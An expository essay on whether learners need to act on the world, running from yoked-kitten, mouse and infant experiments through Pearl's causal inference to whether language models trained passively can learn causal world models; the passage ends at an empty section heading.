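The best-known yoked experiment is by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963), in *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*. They used ten pairs of kittens, most of which they kept in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a drum with striped walls and the rest of the day in the dark. In the drum, one kitten walked around in a harness fixed to one end of a pivoting bar. The other sat in a small gondola at the far end, and the apparatus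 copied the walker's movements to the gondola. The stripes moved past both kittens in the same way, but only the walking kitten caused the motion.

Held and Hein then tested behaviour that depends on sight. A normal kitten lowered towards a table stretches out its forepaws before it touches the surface, and it blinks when an object rushes towards its face. A visual cliff is a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just below one side and far below the other, and a normal kitten steps down on the shallow side. The active kittens did all of this, but the passive kittens did not stretch out their paws or blink, and they went to the deep side about as often as the shallow one. Their pupils reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they were not blind. After 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, they too stretched out their paws and avoided the deep side.

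The passive kittens could still learn these skills, and two days of normal life were enough for them to do so. A 1967 follow-up by Hein and Held suggests that the missing experience was quite specific. They raised kittens in wide collars that hid the kittens' forelegs. These kittens stretched out their paws towards an approaching surface but could not aim them at a particular part of it. They had walked about and seen their view change as they moved, but had never seen their own paws move.

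The passive kittens may also have failed because they had little reason to watch the stripes going past the gondola and stopped looking at them. Richard Walk and colleagues (1988) tested this in *Attention and the Depth Perception of Kittens* by giving restrained kittens something interesting to watch, toy cars moving round a track. These kittens later avoided the deep side of the cliff although they had not moved themselves. This is good evidence that kittens can learn to see depth by watching attentively. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn to aim a paw this way, because aiming requires knowing how their own legs move.

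Even the kitten in the gondola controlled part of what it saw, because it could move its eyes. Hein later proposed that eye movements are an innate link between vision and action, from which other visually guided movements develop. His group had already found that kittens cannot learn visually guided reaching before visually guided walking. If he was right, the carousel took away the kitten's control over walking but not over looking, so its results don't show what happens to an animal that controls neither.

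### Mice in a virtual corridor

Alexander Attinger, Bo Wang and Georg Keller applied the same logic to mice and recorded activity in the visual cortex. They published the experiment in *Cell* in 2017, and Attinger's doctoral thesis, *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (2018), describes it in full. The mice lived in darkness from birth. From the age of 32 days they had six two-hour sessions in the light, one every other day, in which they ran on a ball with their heads held still while a screen around them showed a striped corridor. In each pair, the coupled mouse moved the corridor on both animals' screens by running. The uncoupled mouse could run freely, but its running had no effect on the corridor.

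The researchers then let mice from both groups control the corridor and froze it for one second at random moments while the mice ran. A mouse that expects the walls to slide past as it runs should register an error when they stop. Afterwards the researchers replayed a film of the same corridor movement, freezes included, and measured the response to the freezes while the mouse stood still. They recorded from excitatory neurons in the upper layers of the primary visual cortex.

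| | Coupled mice | Uncoupled mice |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 9 | 9 |
| Excitatory neurons recorded | 2,259 | 2,104 |
| Neurons that responded to a freeze during running | 865 (38.3%) | 425 (20.2%) |
| Average response to the same freeze in the replay | Negligible | About as large as during running |

In the coupled mice, then, the neurons responded to the freeze only when it contradicted what the mouse's running should have produced. In the uncoupled mice they responded to the freeze much as they would to any visual event. Attinger explains this with a simple subtraction. An upper-layer neuron receives excitation that grows with running speed, which acts as a prediction of how fast the walls should move, and inhibition that grows with how fast they do move:

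response ≈ a · (running speed) − b · (speed of the walls)

Suppose that a and b both equal 1. If the mouse runs at 20 cm per second and the walls pass at the same speed, the two inputs cancel and the neuron stays quiet. If the walls stop, the inhibition disappears and the response jumps to 20. Attinger found evidence for this subtraction in normally raised mice by manipulating the inhibitory cells that seem to carry the visual signal. Activating these cells while the walls were frozen eliminated the neurons' response, and silencing the cells increased it.

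Mice raised without coupling still had both inputs. When a mouse began to run, or the walls began to move in a replay, the average response was similar in both groups. The groups differed in how the inputs combined. In coupled mice, neurons excited by running tended to be inhibited by moving walls, while in uncoupled mice they tended to be excited by both. The cortex has to learn to match the two inputs. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* reports that removing these receptors, which many synapses need in order to change with experience, left neurons with a pattern of responses comparable to that of the uncoupled mice.

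The uncoupled mice could not have learned to predict wall speed from running, because the two were unrelated in their experience. In all six sessions the speed of the walls was independent of how fast they ran, so that P(wall speed | running speed) = P(wall speed), and a brain that predicted moving walls from running would have been wrong.

The statistical evidence is modest. With nine mice in a group, an average of 40% of neurons per mouse responded in the coupled group and 26% in the uncoupled group (p = 0.03). Scientists also dispute what the response to a freeze means. In *Redefining sensorimotor mismatch selectivity in the visual cortex*, Muzzu and Saleem (2023) point out that this kind of test compares a running mouse with a stationary one. In their own recordings, a disturbance in a replayed film evoked stronger responses when the animal was running than when it was still, although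 running did not control the film. They think the neurons simply prefer certain visual features and that running amplifies their responses. Attinger replies to a similar objection that a preference for a visual feature would not explain why the neurons' response grows in proportion to the gap between running speed and wall speed, or why their activity tends to fall when the walls begin to move. Even if Muzzu and Saleem are right about the mechanism, the two groups of mice saw the same film and ended up with different cortical responses.

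The effect also faded over eight days in which the mice lived in normal light and controlled the corridor for part of the time. The uncoupled mice's responses to a freeze rose and the coupled mice's fell, so the two groups became alike. Attinger attributes the fall to the coupled mice having over-learned the only kind of movement whose effects they had ever seen, and relates this to the specific deficits Hein and Held found in kittens. *The locus coeruleus broadcasts prediction errors across the cortex* notes that a mouse in the corridor can only move forwards or backwards, and that a given running speed always produces the same visual speed. Because their experience was so narrow, the coupled mice are a poor stand-in for normal ones.

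In a separate set of animals, uncoupled mice learned to steer through a two-dimensional virtual world in six one-hour sessions, and to report freezes in three to five sessions, as the coupled mice did. Both tasks involved coupling, so they don't show what the uncoupled mice could do before they had experienced any. But the results suggest that, as with the kittens, a short period of control makes up for not having had it earlier.

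### People who choose their own examples

Adults already know how their movements affect what they see, so experiments on people usually test whether choosing examples helps them learn a rule about the world. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) compared people who chose examples, people who received them from the experimenter, and yoked people who watched the sequence someone else had chosen. The examples were shapes from two categories that varied in two features, such as the size of a circle and the angle of a line across it. Choosing improved accuracy when the rule depended on one feature, for example when all the large circles were in the same category, but not when the rule combined both features.

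MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the experiment online. Their participants learned which of two television channels an antenna would pick up. Active learners set the antenna's size or angle with the mouse and then saw the channel, while passive learners saw antennas drawn at random. Among 52 participants learning a one-feature rule, the active learners were again more accurate, by 0.73 standard deviations compared with 0.47 in the original study. In a further experiment, yoked learners did worse than active learners although both had seen the same antennas. Unlike in the original study, choosing also helped with the two-feature rule, though the advantage was smaller.

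Choosing what to test could help learners narrow down the possibilities faster. Suppose that antennas range in size from 0 to 600 and that every antenna above some unknown size picks up channel 2. A learner who always tests the middle of the remaining range halves it each time, and after ten tests knows the boundary to within one unit. Ten antennas of random sizes leave, on average, a range of 100 units in which the boundary could lie. Real learners are much less efficient than this, but MacDonald and Frank found that people who chose antennas closer to the boundary learned the rule better.

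This advantage comes from better data, which a yoked partner also receives. An ideal observer who watched the ten tests would also know the boundary to within one unit, because the same labelled examples support the same conclusions no matter who picked them. The yoked learners' lower scores must therefore come from the way people learn. Markant and Gureckis suggest that people consider only a few hypotheses at a time and choose examples to test those. Someone who suspects that size matters may compare two antennas with nearly equal angles but different sizes. The comparison tests that person's hypothesis but teaches little to an observer who suspects that angle matters. Greater attention and motivation might also help the active learner, but Markant and Gureckis argue that the bias towards testing one's own hypothesis could produce the difference by itself.

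According to *Self-Directed Learning* (Gureckis and Markant, 2012), choosing their own experience may help people concentrate on information they lack, reach information they would never get by observing passively, and remember what they learn. Yoked experiments isolate the effect of control by giving a partner the same information, which removes much of the benefit of reaching new information. These experiments may therefore understate the full advantage of acting in the world.

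Control does not help much if the learner has the wrong idea. In *The impact of biased hypothesis generation on self-directed learning*, Markant (2016) gave all 112 participants in an experiment control over their examples and varied only the shapes. With dials, whose radius and angle are easy to tell apart, people reached 94% accuracy on one-feature rules and 71% on two-feature rules. With rectangles, whose height and width people tend to see together, they reached 81% on one-feature rules and 88% on two-feature rules. People tested the kind of rule that the shapes brought to mind, and many kept doing so to the end. In *Effects of Biased Hypothesis Generation on Self-Directed Category Learning*, Markant (2019) describes the evidence for self-directed learning outside the laboratory as mixed.

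This may be why some passive learning beforehand makes choosing more useful. In MacDonald and Frank's last experiment, people who received random antennas before choosing their own improved more than people who did the reverse, and they chose more informative antennas. Seeing random examples first seems to have given them a better idea of what to test. Which order works better probably depends on the task, since MacDonald and Frank cite earlier work on word learning in which starting with active practice was better.

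### Learning by exposure

Infants learn a great deal before they can crawl and explore on their own. *Predictive learning*, a page from an online textbook of computational neuroscience, attributes much of this to prediction, in which the infant watches the world and learns what tends to happen next. The clearest experiment is on hearing, where the experimenter can control the input completely.

Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, played babies two minutes of synthetic speech built from four invented three-syllable words, such as "bidaku" and "golabu". The words came in random order with no pauses or changes of stress, so only the sequence of syllables indicated where one word ended and the next began. After "bida", the next syllable was always "ku". After "ku", the next syllable was the first syllable of one of the other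 three words, each with a probability of one third. A language model that had learned these probabilities would have a surprisal of 0 nats inside a word and 1.10 nats at the start of a new one.

The researchers then measured how long the babies listened to different sequences, because babies tend to listen longer to what is new. They listened for an average of 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to the same syllables in an order they had never heard. A second group listened for 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 seconds to sequences that straddled a word boundary, which had occurred in the stream but less predictably. The differences were under a second, with 24 babies in each experiment, but they went the same way in both. Nothing the babies did during the two minutes changed what they heard. They learned from the statistics of a fixed stream, much as a language model does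 in pretraining, though on a vastly smaller scale.

*Unsupervised Pretraining in Biological Neural Networks* (Zhong et al., 2025, *Nature*) reports a similar result in the visual cortex of mice. The researchers recorded up to 90,000 neurons at once while mice learned to tell apart virtual corridors with different wall textures, one of which led to a reward. Other mice ran through the same corridors without any reward. Most of the changes in the trained mice's visual cortex also appeared in the unrewarded mice. Mice that had this unrewarded exposure first then learned a rewarded task faster.

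This is good evidence that much learning in the visual cortex needs neither a reward nor a task. It is weaker evidence about passive learning, because the unrewarded mice moved the walls past them by running, so they were coupled in Attinger's terms. Testing whether control mattered would have required yoked mice that saw the same corridors but could not move the walls by running.

Children with spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, are the closest thing to a natural experiment in people. In the severe forms, weakness begins in infancy and many children never crawl or walk. If general intelligence developed through moving around the world, these children should fall far behind. *Intelligence and Cognitive Function in Children and Adolescents with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* (von Gontard et al., 2002) found intelligence in the normal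 range among 96 patients aged 6 to 18, comparable to that of their siblings and of healthy children. Some later studies of the most severe form report delays in language and thinking. It is hard to say whether these results come from the lack of movement, the disease's effects on the brain, or the difficulty of testing a child who can barely speak or point.

These children also have more control over what they sense than their weakness suggests. They can usually direct their gaze, and those who can speak may ask other people to do things for them. Their development is evidence that a child can acquire normal intelligence with very little locomotion, but it doesn't show what would happen to a child who could not choose where to look.

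### Which abilities depend on acting

The yoked learners in these experiments lacked a connection between their own movements and what they sensed. The kitten in the gondola saw the same images as its partner, but the two had different data if we count each kitten's own movements. The walking kitten could learn how a step changes the view because its own steps caused the changes. The passive kitten's view changed with its partner's steps, so it could not learn by looking how its own movements affected what it saw. The uncoupled mouse could not learn the effect of its running either, because its running did not change what it sensed.

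The abilities that depend on acting are therefore those that use this connection, such as aiming a limb and telling self-caused motion from motion in the world. An animal has to practise these itself, partly because its limbs differ in size and strength from any other animal's and change as it grows. The practice can be short, since kittens needed two days and mice about a week.

Learning patterns that don't involve the learner's own body does not seem to require action. Babies can find words in a stream of syllables they cannot influence, and Walk's kittens learned about depth by watching cars. Control mainly makes learning these patterns more efficient, by letting people collect examples that bear on their question. How much it helps depends on how scarce examples are and whether the learner has a good question.

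The experiments have barely tested the cases between these, because almost every "passive" learner in them could still move its eyes. In vision, nobody has shown how much an animal learns if it controls neither its body nor its gaze. The syllable experiment comes closest to testing learning with no control, but its learners heard just two minutes of a very simple language.

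## Can a learner that only observes still learn causes and a model of the world?

Observation alone often cannot show what causes what, however much data a learner has, because different causes can produce exactly the same observations. In those cases, someone has to change something and see what happens. That person does not have to be the learner, and much of the disagreement about passive AI is about whether a system can learn enough from records of changes other people made.

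The babies who found words in a stream of syllables only needed to learn which syllable tends to follow which. Learning a model of the world is harder because the model must also cover what would happen if someone acted. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) lists uses of the term "world model" that range from models of how an environment changes to models that generate future observations and actions together. For questions about causes, the useful sense is a model that gives P(z′|z, a), the probability that the world will be in state z′ next if it is in state z now and the learner takes action a.

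### Why acting might be necessary

The best-known argument that a learner has to act comes from *Generating meaning* (2024), by Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, including Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark. They start from the point that an organism's generative model has to help keep its body alive. To do that, the organism must control what it senses, so its model must capture how its actions change its sensations. Organisms also constantly test their models by acting. Someone who lifts a full cup expecting it to be empty discovers the mistake at once. Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues conclude that these interventions ground the model in the world, that this grounding is essential for genuine understanding, and that passively trained AI lacks it.

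Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, uses his cat to illustrate what acting adds. He usually sees the cat and his furniture together although neither causes the other to appear, whereas treading on the cat's tail causes the wailing and scratching that follow. A creature that has to choose its actions needs to know the difference. Di Paolo, White and colleagues (2024), in *Active inference goes to school*, add that an active agent comes to model itself as the cause of changes in what it senses. They cite work with three-month-old babies, who cannot yet grasp objects well and do not understand other people's goal-directed actions. After handling toys in Velcro mittens, the babies recognised the same action when an experimenter performed it, so doing something themselves apparently helped them learn from watching.

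Acting is clearly a good way to learn causes, but showing that it is essential would also require showing that nothing else could supply the same knowledge. Three of the co-authors, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025), have since allowed in *Shared worlds, shared minds* that agency may be unnecessary if datasets are large and diverse enough, because the data could contain every contingency that matters. But they expect that such a learner could learn only what people know and have expressed, because it could not run its own experiments. A learner that interacts with the world has an effectively endless supply of new data. It also needs to model only the causes and effects that matter to it, so its model can be smaller.

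They acknowledge that training by interaction takes a lot of time, energy and computing, and that current methods cope badly with noisy settings that change in real time. They also think that children rarely learn as passively as a language model does, since even a child who watches a teacher has goals and a social relationship with the teacher.

A learner that only observes can probably learn more in some subjects than in others. A reader can combine two published theorems into a new one and check the proof without doing an experiment, but reading won't reveal the side effects of a drug that nobody has taken.

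### Observation and intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the mathematics that most researchers use for this problem. It distinguishes P(B|A = 1), the probability of B when we observe that A is 1, from P(B|do(A = 1)), the probability of B when someone sets A to 1.

Suppose a control panel has two lamps, A and B. Each is on half the time, and they agree 90% of the time. The panel could be wired so that A causes B, with A coming on at random and B copying it with probability 0.9. It could also be wired the other way, so that B causes A. Or both lamps could copy a hidden switch, each with probability of about 0.947, which also makes them agree 90% of the time. In all three cases, an observer who sees that A is on should expect B to be on with probability 0.9.

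To calculate the effect of an intervention, Pearl writes the joint probability as a product with one factor for each variable given its causes, then deletes the factor for the variable that someone has set. If A causes B, the product is P(A)P(B|A). Setting A to 1 deletes P(A) and leaves P(B|A = 1), which is 0.9. If B causes A, the product is P(B)P(A|B). Setting A deletes P(A|B) and leaves P(B), so B is still on with probability 0.5, because forcing lamp A on by hand doesn't affect the lamp that normally controls it.

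| Wiring | P(B = 1 given A = 1 observed) | P(B = 1 given do(A = 1)) | P(A = 1 given do(B = 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B causes A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| A hidden switch causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A system trained to predict the lamps would have the same average surprisal, 1.02 nats per pair of readings, whichever of the three wirings it used as its model. Training on the readings alone therefore cannot show which wiring is right, even with a million more readings. But if someone forces A on ten times and B comes on nine of those times, the odds that A causes B rise by a factor of about 40 against either of the other wirings.

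A learner that only observes can infer more about causes when there are more variables. Suppose either of two switches can turn on a lamp. The switches are unrelated overall, but when the lamp is on and one switch is off, the other must be on. This pattern suggests that the switches are the causes and the lamp is the effect, provided that nothing hidden is producing it by coincidence.

Observation can also be enough when the learner has recorded the right third variable and knows what role it plays. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. A drug lowers the death rate from 60% to 40% among them, and from 10% to 5% among the mildly ill. Doctors give it to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Then 36.5% of treated patients die, compared with 15% of untreated patients, and the drug looks deadly. The correction averages over severity, c, in the proportions found among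 all patients:

P(death|do(drug)) = Σ_c P(death|drug, c) · P(c)

This gives a death rate of 22.5% if everyone gets the drug and 35% if nobody does. We can calculate these rates without a trial, but only if we already know that severity influences both the prescription and the outcome and that nothing else important does, which the figures alone don't show.

An action counts as an intervention in Pearl's sense only if it sets a variable independently of its usual causes. The doctors in the hospital example acted for reasons that were connected with the outcome, so their actions did not meet this condition. A person who takes a painkiller whenever a headache is coming on may also notice that painkillers come before headaches, though they don't cause them. As with the antennas, an observer who knows that somebody forced lamp A on can draw the same conclusion as the person who pressed the switch.

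### Learning from reported interventions

Much text, including recipes, repair manuals, laboratory notes and stories, describes what people did and what happened next, so a language model that learns from it is not limited to raw correlations between events. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that, because language reflects the world, a system that predicts language well must also implicitly model the world.

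In the lamp example, suppose the training text contains many honest reports of the form "she forced lamp A on by hand, and lamp B came on" or "and lamp B stayed dark". The data then include whether somebody forced the lamp. If A causes B, a model that has learned this has an average surprisal of 0.33 nats on the outcome, compared with 0.69 for a model that treats the outcome as a coin toss. Pretraining can therefore favor the correct causal belief, even though the model never touches a lamp. Texts also often state causes outright, as in "the hall light works from the switch by the door", so a learner may not have to infer them.

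This reply refutes the claim that a passive predictor cannot, in principle, learn about causes, but it does less to close the gap between reading about experiments and running them. Clark accepts that words give these systems "a real window onto our world". But he calls their training text "a kind of verbal fossil trail" of the effects of human action, and compares them to someone with a huge library of past experiments and no way to run a new one. Even in a perfect library, a reader torn between two explanations may find that nobody has done the experiment that would separate them. People also leave most ordinary outcomes unrecorded, and are more likely to write about a surprising result than a dull one. If people reported lamp A only when lamp B came on, a reader would conclude that B always follows A.

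Some interventions are missing from a passive learner's data because the learner would have to make them itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a person whose only sensory input is a stream of pictures from dozens of security cameras, and who wants to know which of the people on the screens they are. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but they could identify themselves very quickly by waving a hand. They could not do this by watching recordings of other people waving.

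Di Paolo and colleagues object that any facts a language model recovers about the world still rest on the embodied experience of the people who wrote the text. That is true, but most of what people know about causes is also second-hand. Few people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have run a study of it. Clark makes the better point that people bring first-hand experience of causing things to what they read, and that this lets them truly understand a sentence about a cat scratching the person who stepped on its tail. Experiments may not yet be able to settle whether a system without such experience understands the sentence or only handles it correctly. A review by Mitchell and Krakauer, cited by Kulveit and colleagues, concluded that cognitive science was not yet equipped to say whether language models understand.

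### How much robot data a video model needs

An easier question to answer is how much interaction a learner needs after it has watched a great deal. Results from V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, give a rough answer for one kind of task. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025, *V-JEPA 2*) first trained the model on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the model predict a learned summary of the missing parts rather than their exact pixels. Many of the videos showed people doing things, including 134,000 hours from a collection of online tutorials.

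This produced a model that could recognise movements and anticipate what a person in a kitchen would do next. But video shows a sequence of states without recording the actions that led from one to the next. Assran and colleagues write that the model's predictions at this stage "do not directly take into account the causal effect of actions". In the notation above, it had learned something like P(z′|z), without the action a.

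To supply the missing part, they froze the video model and trained a second network on top of it with less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Each recording included the gripper's position in every frame, so the researchers could calculate its movement from one frame to the next and treat that as the action. The second network learned to predict the summary of the next frame from the current frames, the gripper's position and the action. The recordings had no rewards or success labels, and they included both failed and successful attempts.

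The system then plans by searching. It receives a picture of the goal, such as the gripper in a certain place, and chooses the sequence of actions a whose predicted result is closest to it:

a* = argmin_a ‖ P(z, a) − z_goal ‖

Here P is the second network, and z and z_goal are summaries of the current picture and the goal picture. The program samples many action sequences, keeps the best, samples again near those, and after several rounds carries out only the first action. It then takes a new picture and plans again. Assran and colleagues ran the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It brought the gripper to within 4 cm of its target in the reported reaching tests. It could also pick objects up and put them down, but for that task the researchers gave it pictures of the intermediate stages.

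The model had about 16,000 hours of passive video for every hour of robot data. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, singles out this step from passive video to planning as critical. It suggests that most of what a robot needs to know about how things look and move can come from watching, and that learning to control an arm takes little extra data. The ratio doesn't measure how much each stage contributed, since that would require training the second network without the video stage, or with more or fewer robot hours.

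V-JEPA 2 also did not act while it learned. Its robot data were recordings of people operating an arm by remote control. The network had no influence on these recordings, so even the 62 hours were passive in the sense that pretraining is. Unlike the internet video, they recorded each action with its result, which is roughly what the kitten in the gondola lacked. Robot arms of the same make, unlike two kittens, are nearly interchangeable, so recordings from one arm can teach a model to control another. The operators chose their movements for a purpose, whereas an experimenter would choose them at random, but this probably matters little here because the command largely determines where the gripper goes, whatever the operator's reasons.

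### A model that watched through a child's eyes

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University also tested passive learning from data that somebody else gathered actively. A child had worn a head-mounted camera for a few hours at a time between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The researchers used 61 hours of this video, about 1% of the child's waking life over that period, together with transcripts of what people said nearby. They trained a model to match each utterance with the frames that accompanied it rather than with other frames.

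The trained model matched a word to the right one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It had no built-in knowledge of language and could not point, ask or look elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that children need special learning mechanisms or active exploration to connect their first nouns with objects.

However, the child's own actions shaped the recordings. By turning towards a ball, the child put it in the middle of the picture, and adults tend to name what a child is attending to. The recordings therefore paired words with objects more often than video from a camera on a shelf would have. Measuring how much this helped would require training the same model on an equal amount of video from a fixed camera. Human choices shape text too, on a larger scale, because people chose what to investigate before they wrote about it. Learning which pictures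 go with which words, as Vong's model did, is also far short of learning what would happen if the child threw the ball.

### Predicting orbits without the mechanics

A learner can predict well without finding the causes behind what it predicts. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated solar systems, in which planets of various masses move around a sun according to Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the kind of network most language models use, on 10 million sequences (20 billion tokens) to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

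Newton's law gives the force between a planet and the sun from their masses and the distance between them. If the model had learned the law, it should be able to pick up the forces from a few examples. Vafa and colleagues gave it 1% of the true forces on planets in our solar system and trained it further to predict the rest, but its predictions were poor. They then had it predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. Searches on five samples of systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force depended on a single mass through nested cosines and did not depend on distance. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

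They found something similar in the board game Othello. Models trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. When the researchers trained such a model further to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the legal moves on that board were frequently the same as those on the real board. The models had apparently learned as much about the board as they needed to predict the next move. Learning to predict moves also didn't make transformers more consistent at treating two games that led to the same board as equivalent. They scored 0.703, against 0.708 for transformers starting from scratch, where 1 is perfect. Several other kinds of network did improve.

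*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that learning by watching did not cause this failure. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, which start out unrelated to each other. A model that hasn't learned that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501 will struggle to calculate a distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to the positions it saw during training so that small errors would not grow.

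Liu and colleagues also varied how many past positions the model could use. With 100 past positions, the size and shape of the planet's ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the model's internal states (R² of about 0.998), and the force less accurately (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, the force was easier to read than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999. They call the first kind of model Keplerian, after the astronomer who found that planets move in ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

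The models in both studies only observed the planets, so a passive learner can come to represent forces. But the Newtonian model needed help from people who already knew the answer. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's equations need only the current position and the one before. Their simulations were also simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues, with a single interval between observations. Even if researchers can read a force from a network's internal states, the network may not use it. The Keplerian model was better at predicting far ahead because noise affects it less, so training on prediction alone would tend to favour it.

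The difference would show up if a passing body knocked a planet off course. A model that continues the ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would keep predicting the old orbit for some time, whereas a model that calculates the force from the last two positions would be right again almost immediately. Liu and colleagues speculate for similar reasons that a learner needs the mechanism to cope with cases far outside its training data. A passive learner could also learn how disturbed planets move if its data included some, but data from undisturbed orbits would not favor the mechanism over the fitted ellipse. Astronomers could not disturb planets either, but Newton also had the results of experiments with falling and colliding bodies on Earth.

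### What a competent agent must have learned

Another approach is to ask what a system must know to act well, however it learned. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent whose decisions stay close to the best possible when its environment changes in many ways must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model becomes exact as the agent's decisions approach the best possible. In the hospital example, an adviser who has learned only that treated patients die more often will tell doctors to withhold the drug. Once the hospital starts giving the drug at random, treated patients will die less often than the others, which will show that the advice was wrong. To give good advice under any policy, the adviser needs to know what the drug does.

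*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that pursue many goals. It shows that an agent which comes close enough to the best possible performance on a large set of simple goals has learned a model of its environment, because its choices contain enough information to simulate that environment. Some AI researchers hope to avoid learning such a model by building agents that go straight from situations to actions, but those agents would also learn one if they performed this well.

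In the proof, an investigator infers the agent's estimates from its choices between goals. Suppose a sticky door opens 70% of the time when someone pushes it, and the agent will push it ten times. The investigator offers it a choice of two goals, "the door opens at most k times" and "the door opens more than k times". When k is 6, a good agent chooses "more than 6", which has probability 0.65. When k is 7, it chooses "at most 7", which has probability 0.62. From this switch, the investigator can infer that the agent's estimate is close to 0.7, although the agent has never stated it. More pushes make the inferred value more precise, and repeating the procedure for every state and action yields the whole of P(z′|z, a).

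The original proof applies to environments that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of the state, as animals and robots normally do.

These theorems support the claim by Pezzulo and his co-authors that competent action depends on a model of what actions do, since a learner that knows only which events go together would fail at many goals. But the theorems hold regardless of how the agent learned the model. It could have done so by pushing doors, by watching recordings of other people pushing them, or by reading about doors. If a system trained only on recordings reaches a wide range of goals in some environment, it has learned the effects of actions there without acting.

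## Does a deployed language model act on its own inputs?

A deployed language model is a trained model in use, normally with fixed weights. Each word it writes changes its input, because the word becomes part of the text it continues from. How closely this resembles an animal's control over what it senses depends on where the rest of the input comes from. If the model only writes, all of its input after the user's question is text it wrote. If it can search the web or run commands, some of the input comes from the world in response to what it wrote.

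### Writing its own input

On human text, a model's average surprisal is the entropy of the text plus the gap between the text and the model, H(D) + KL(D‖p_θ). When the model writes the text itself, its own distribution p_θ takes the place of D:

E_{x∼p_θ} [ −log p_θ(x) ] = H(p_θ) + KL(p_θ‖p_θ) = H(p_θ)

When a model predicts its own samples, its predictions match the distribution that produced them, so it makes no avoidable error. Suppose that in human writing "The cat slept on the" leads to "sofa" and "piano" equally often, but a model gives "sofa" a probability of 0.8 and "piano" 0.2. On human text, its average surprisal for this word is 0.92 nats, of which 0.69 comes from the text's unpredictability and 0.22 from the model's error (figures are rounded). On its own samples, the average is 0.50 nats, all from the samples' unpredictability.

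Total surprisal is not always lower on the model's own text than on human text. If human writers chose "sofa" 80% of the time and the model gave the two words equal probability, its average surprisal would be 0.69 on both kinds of text, but 0.19 of that would be avoidable on human text and none on the model's own.

This success is trivial because any predictor has no gap on its own output, even one that writes gibberish because it gives every word in its vocabulary the same probability. The model also doesn't act to reduce its surprisal. In the first example, the program draws "piano" one time in five, matching the model's probability, whereas a system that acted to reduce its surprisal would always write "sofa". Some programs do always take the most probable word. This lowers the surprisal, and the text often becomes repetitive, somewhat like an agent that avoids surprise by staying in a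 dark room. But the programmers chose that rule, and generating the text doesn't change the weights. Plain generation therefore has influence and feedback but no credit.

The gap is zero whatever the model writes, so it cannot reveal a mistake. If the model gives the wrong year for a battle, the best continuation may be a consistent account of the wrong year. Teacher forcing kept the model from building on its own mistakes during pretraining. The damage from a slip depends on whether the model can get back to familiar text. Suppose the model is writing 100 words and has a 1% chance at each word of slipping into text unlike anything it trained on. If each slip spoiled only one word, slips would spoil one word on average. If the model never recovered, the average would be about 37 words. If it had a 20% chance of recovering at each later word, the average would be between four and five.

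### Searching and using tools

A search tool lets the model receive words that it could not have written. Suppose a user asks whether the swimming pool is open this evening, and the model gives yes and no equal probability. Developers have trained the model to write a search query in a fixed format in such cases. The program that runs the model recognises the format, stops drawing words, sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from a text with a notice that the pool has closed for repairs, so it can tell the user.

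A search query is much like an eye movement. The viewer in the earlier example gained 0.69 nats by looking at the animal to find out whether she was seeing a farm or a zoo. The search yields the same amount, since it also settles a question with two equally likely answers. Looking and searching change only the input that arrives, not the farm or the pool. A badly chosen query returns nothing useful, just as looking at the sky would not have told the viewer which scene it was. Other tools are more like hands, because a model that edits a file or books a swimming lane changes the world. It may later read the file or the booking.

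The two loops also differ. People move their eyes about three times a second, and light reaches them whether they move or not. A model receives nothing between one tool result and the next, so if the pool reopens while the model is writing its answer, it cannot detect the change. The model assigns a probability to each word of the search results, as it did to text in pretraining, but in ordinary use the resulting surprisal does not change the weights. A surprising result affects what the model writes next only because it is now part of the text.

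Some systems with a search engine lack this loop. In the simplest retrieval systems, a program searches a database with the user's question and adds the results to the model's input before the model writes anything. The model receives new information but has no part in choosing it, like the kitten in the gondola.

In 2023, Kulveit and colleagues argued that the supposed passivity of language models was mostly a matter of degree, because a model's outputs affect the world even if it has no body. The main gap they saw was that models mostly could not perceive these effects. They counted web search as a minimal way of closing this gap, but noted that nothing learned this way reached the training of later models. Within a single conversation, a model with tools can now perceive the effects of its actions.

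### Mistaking an action for evidence

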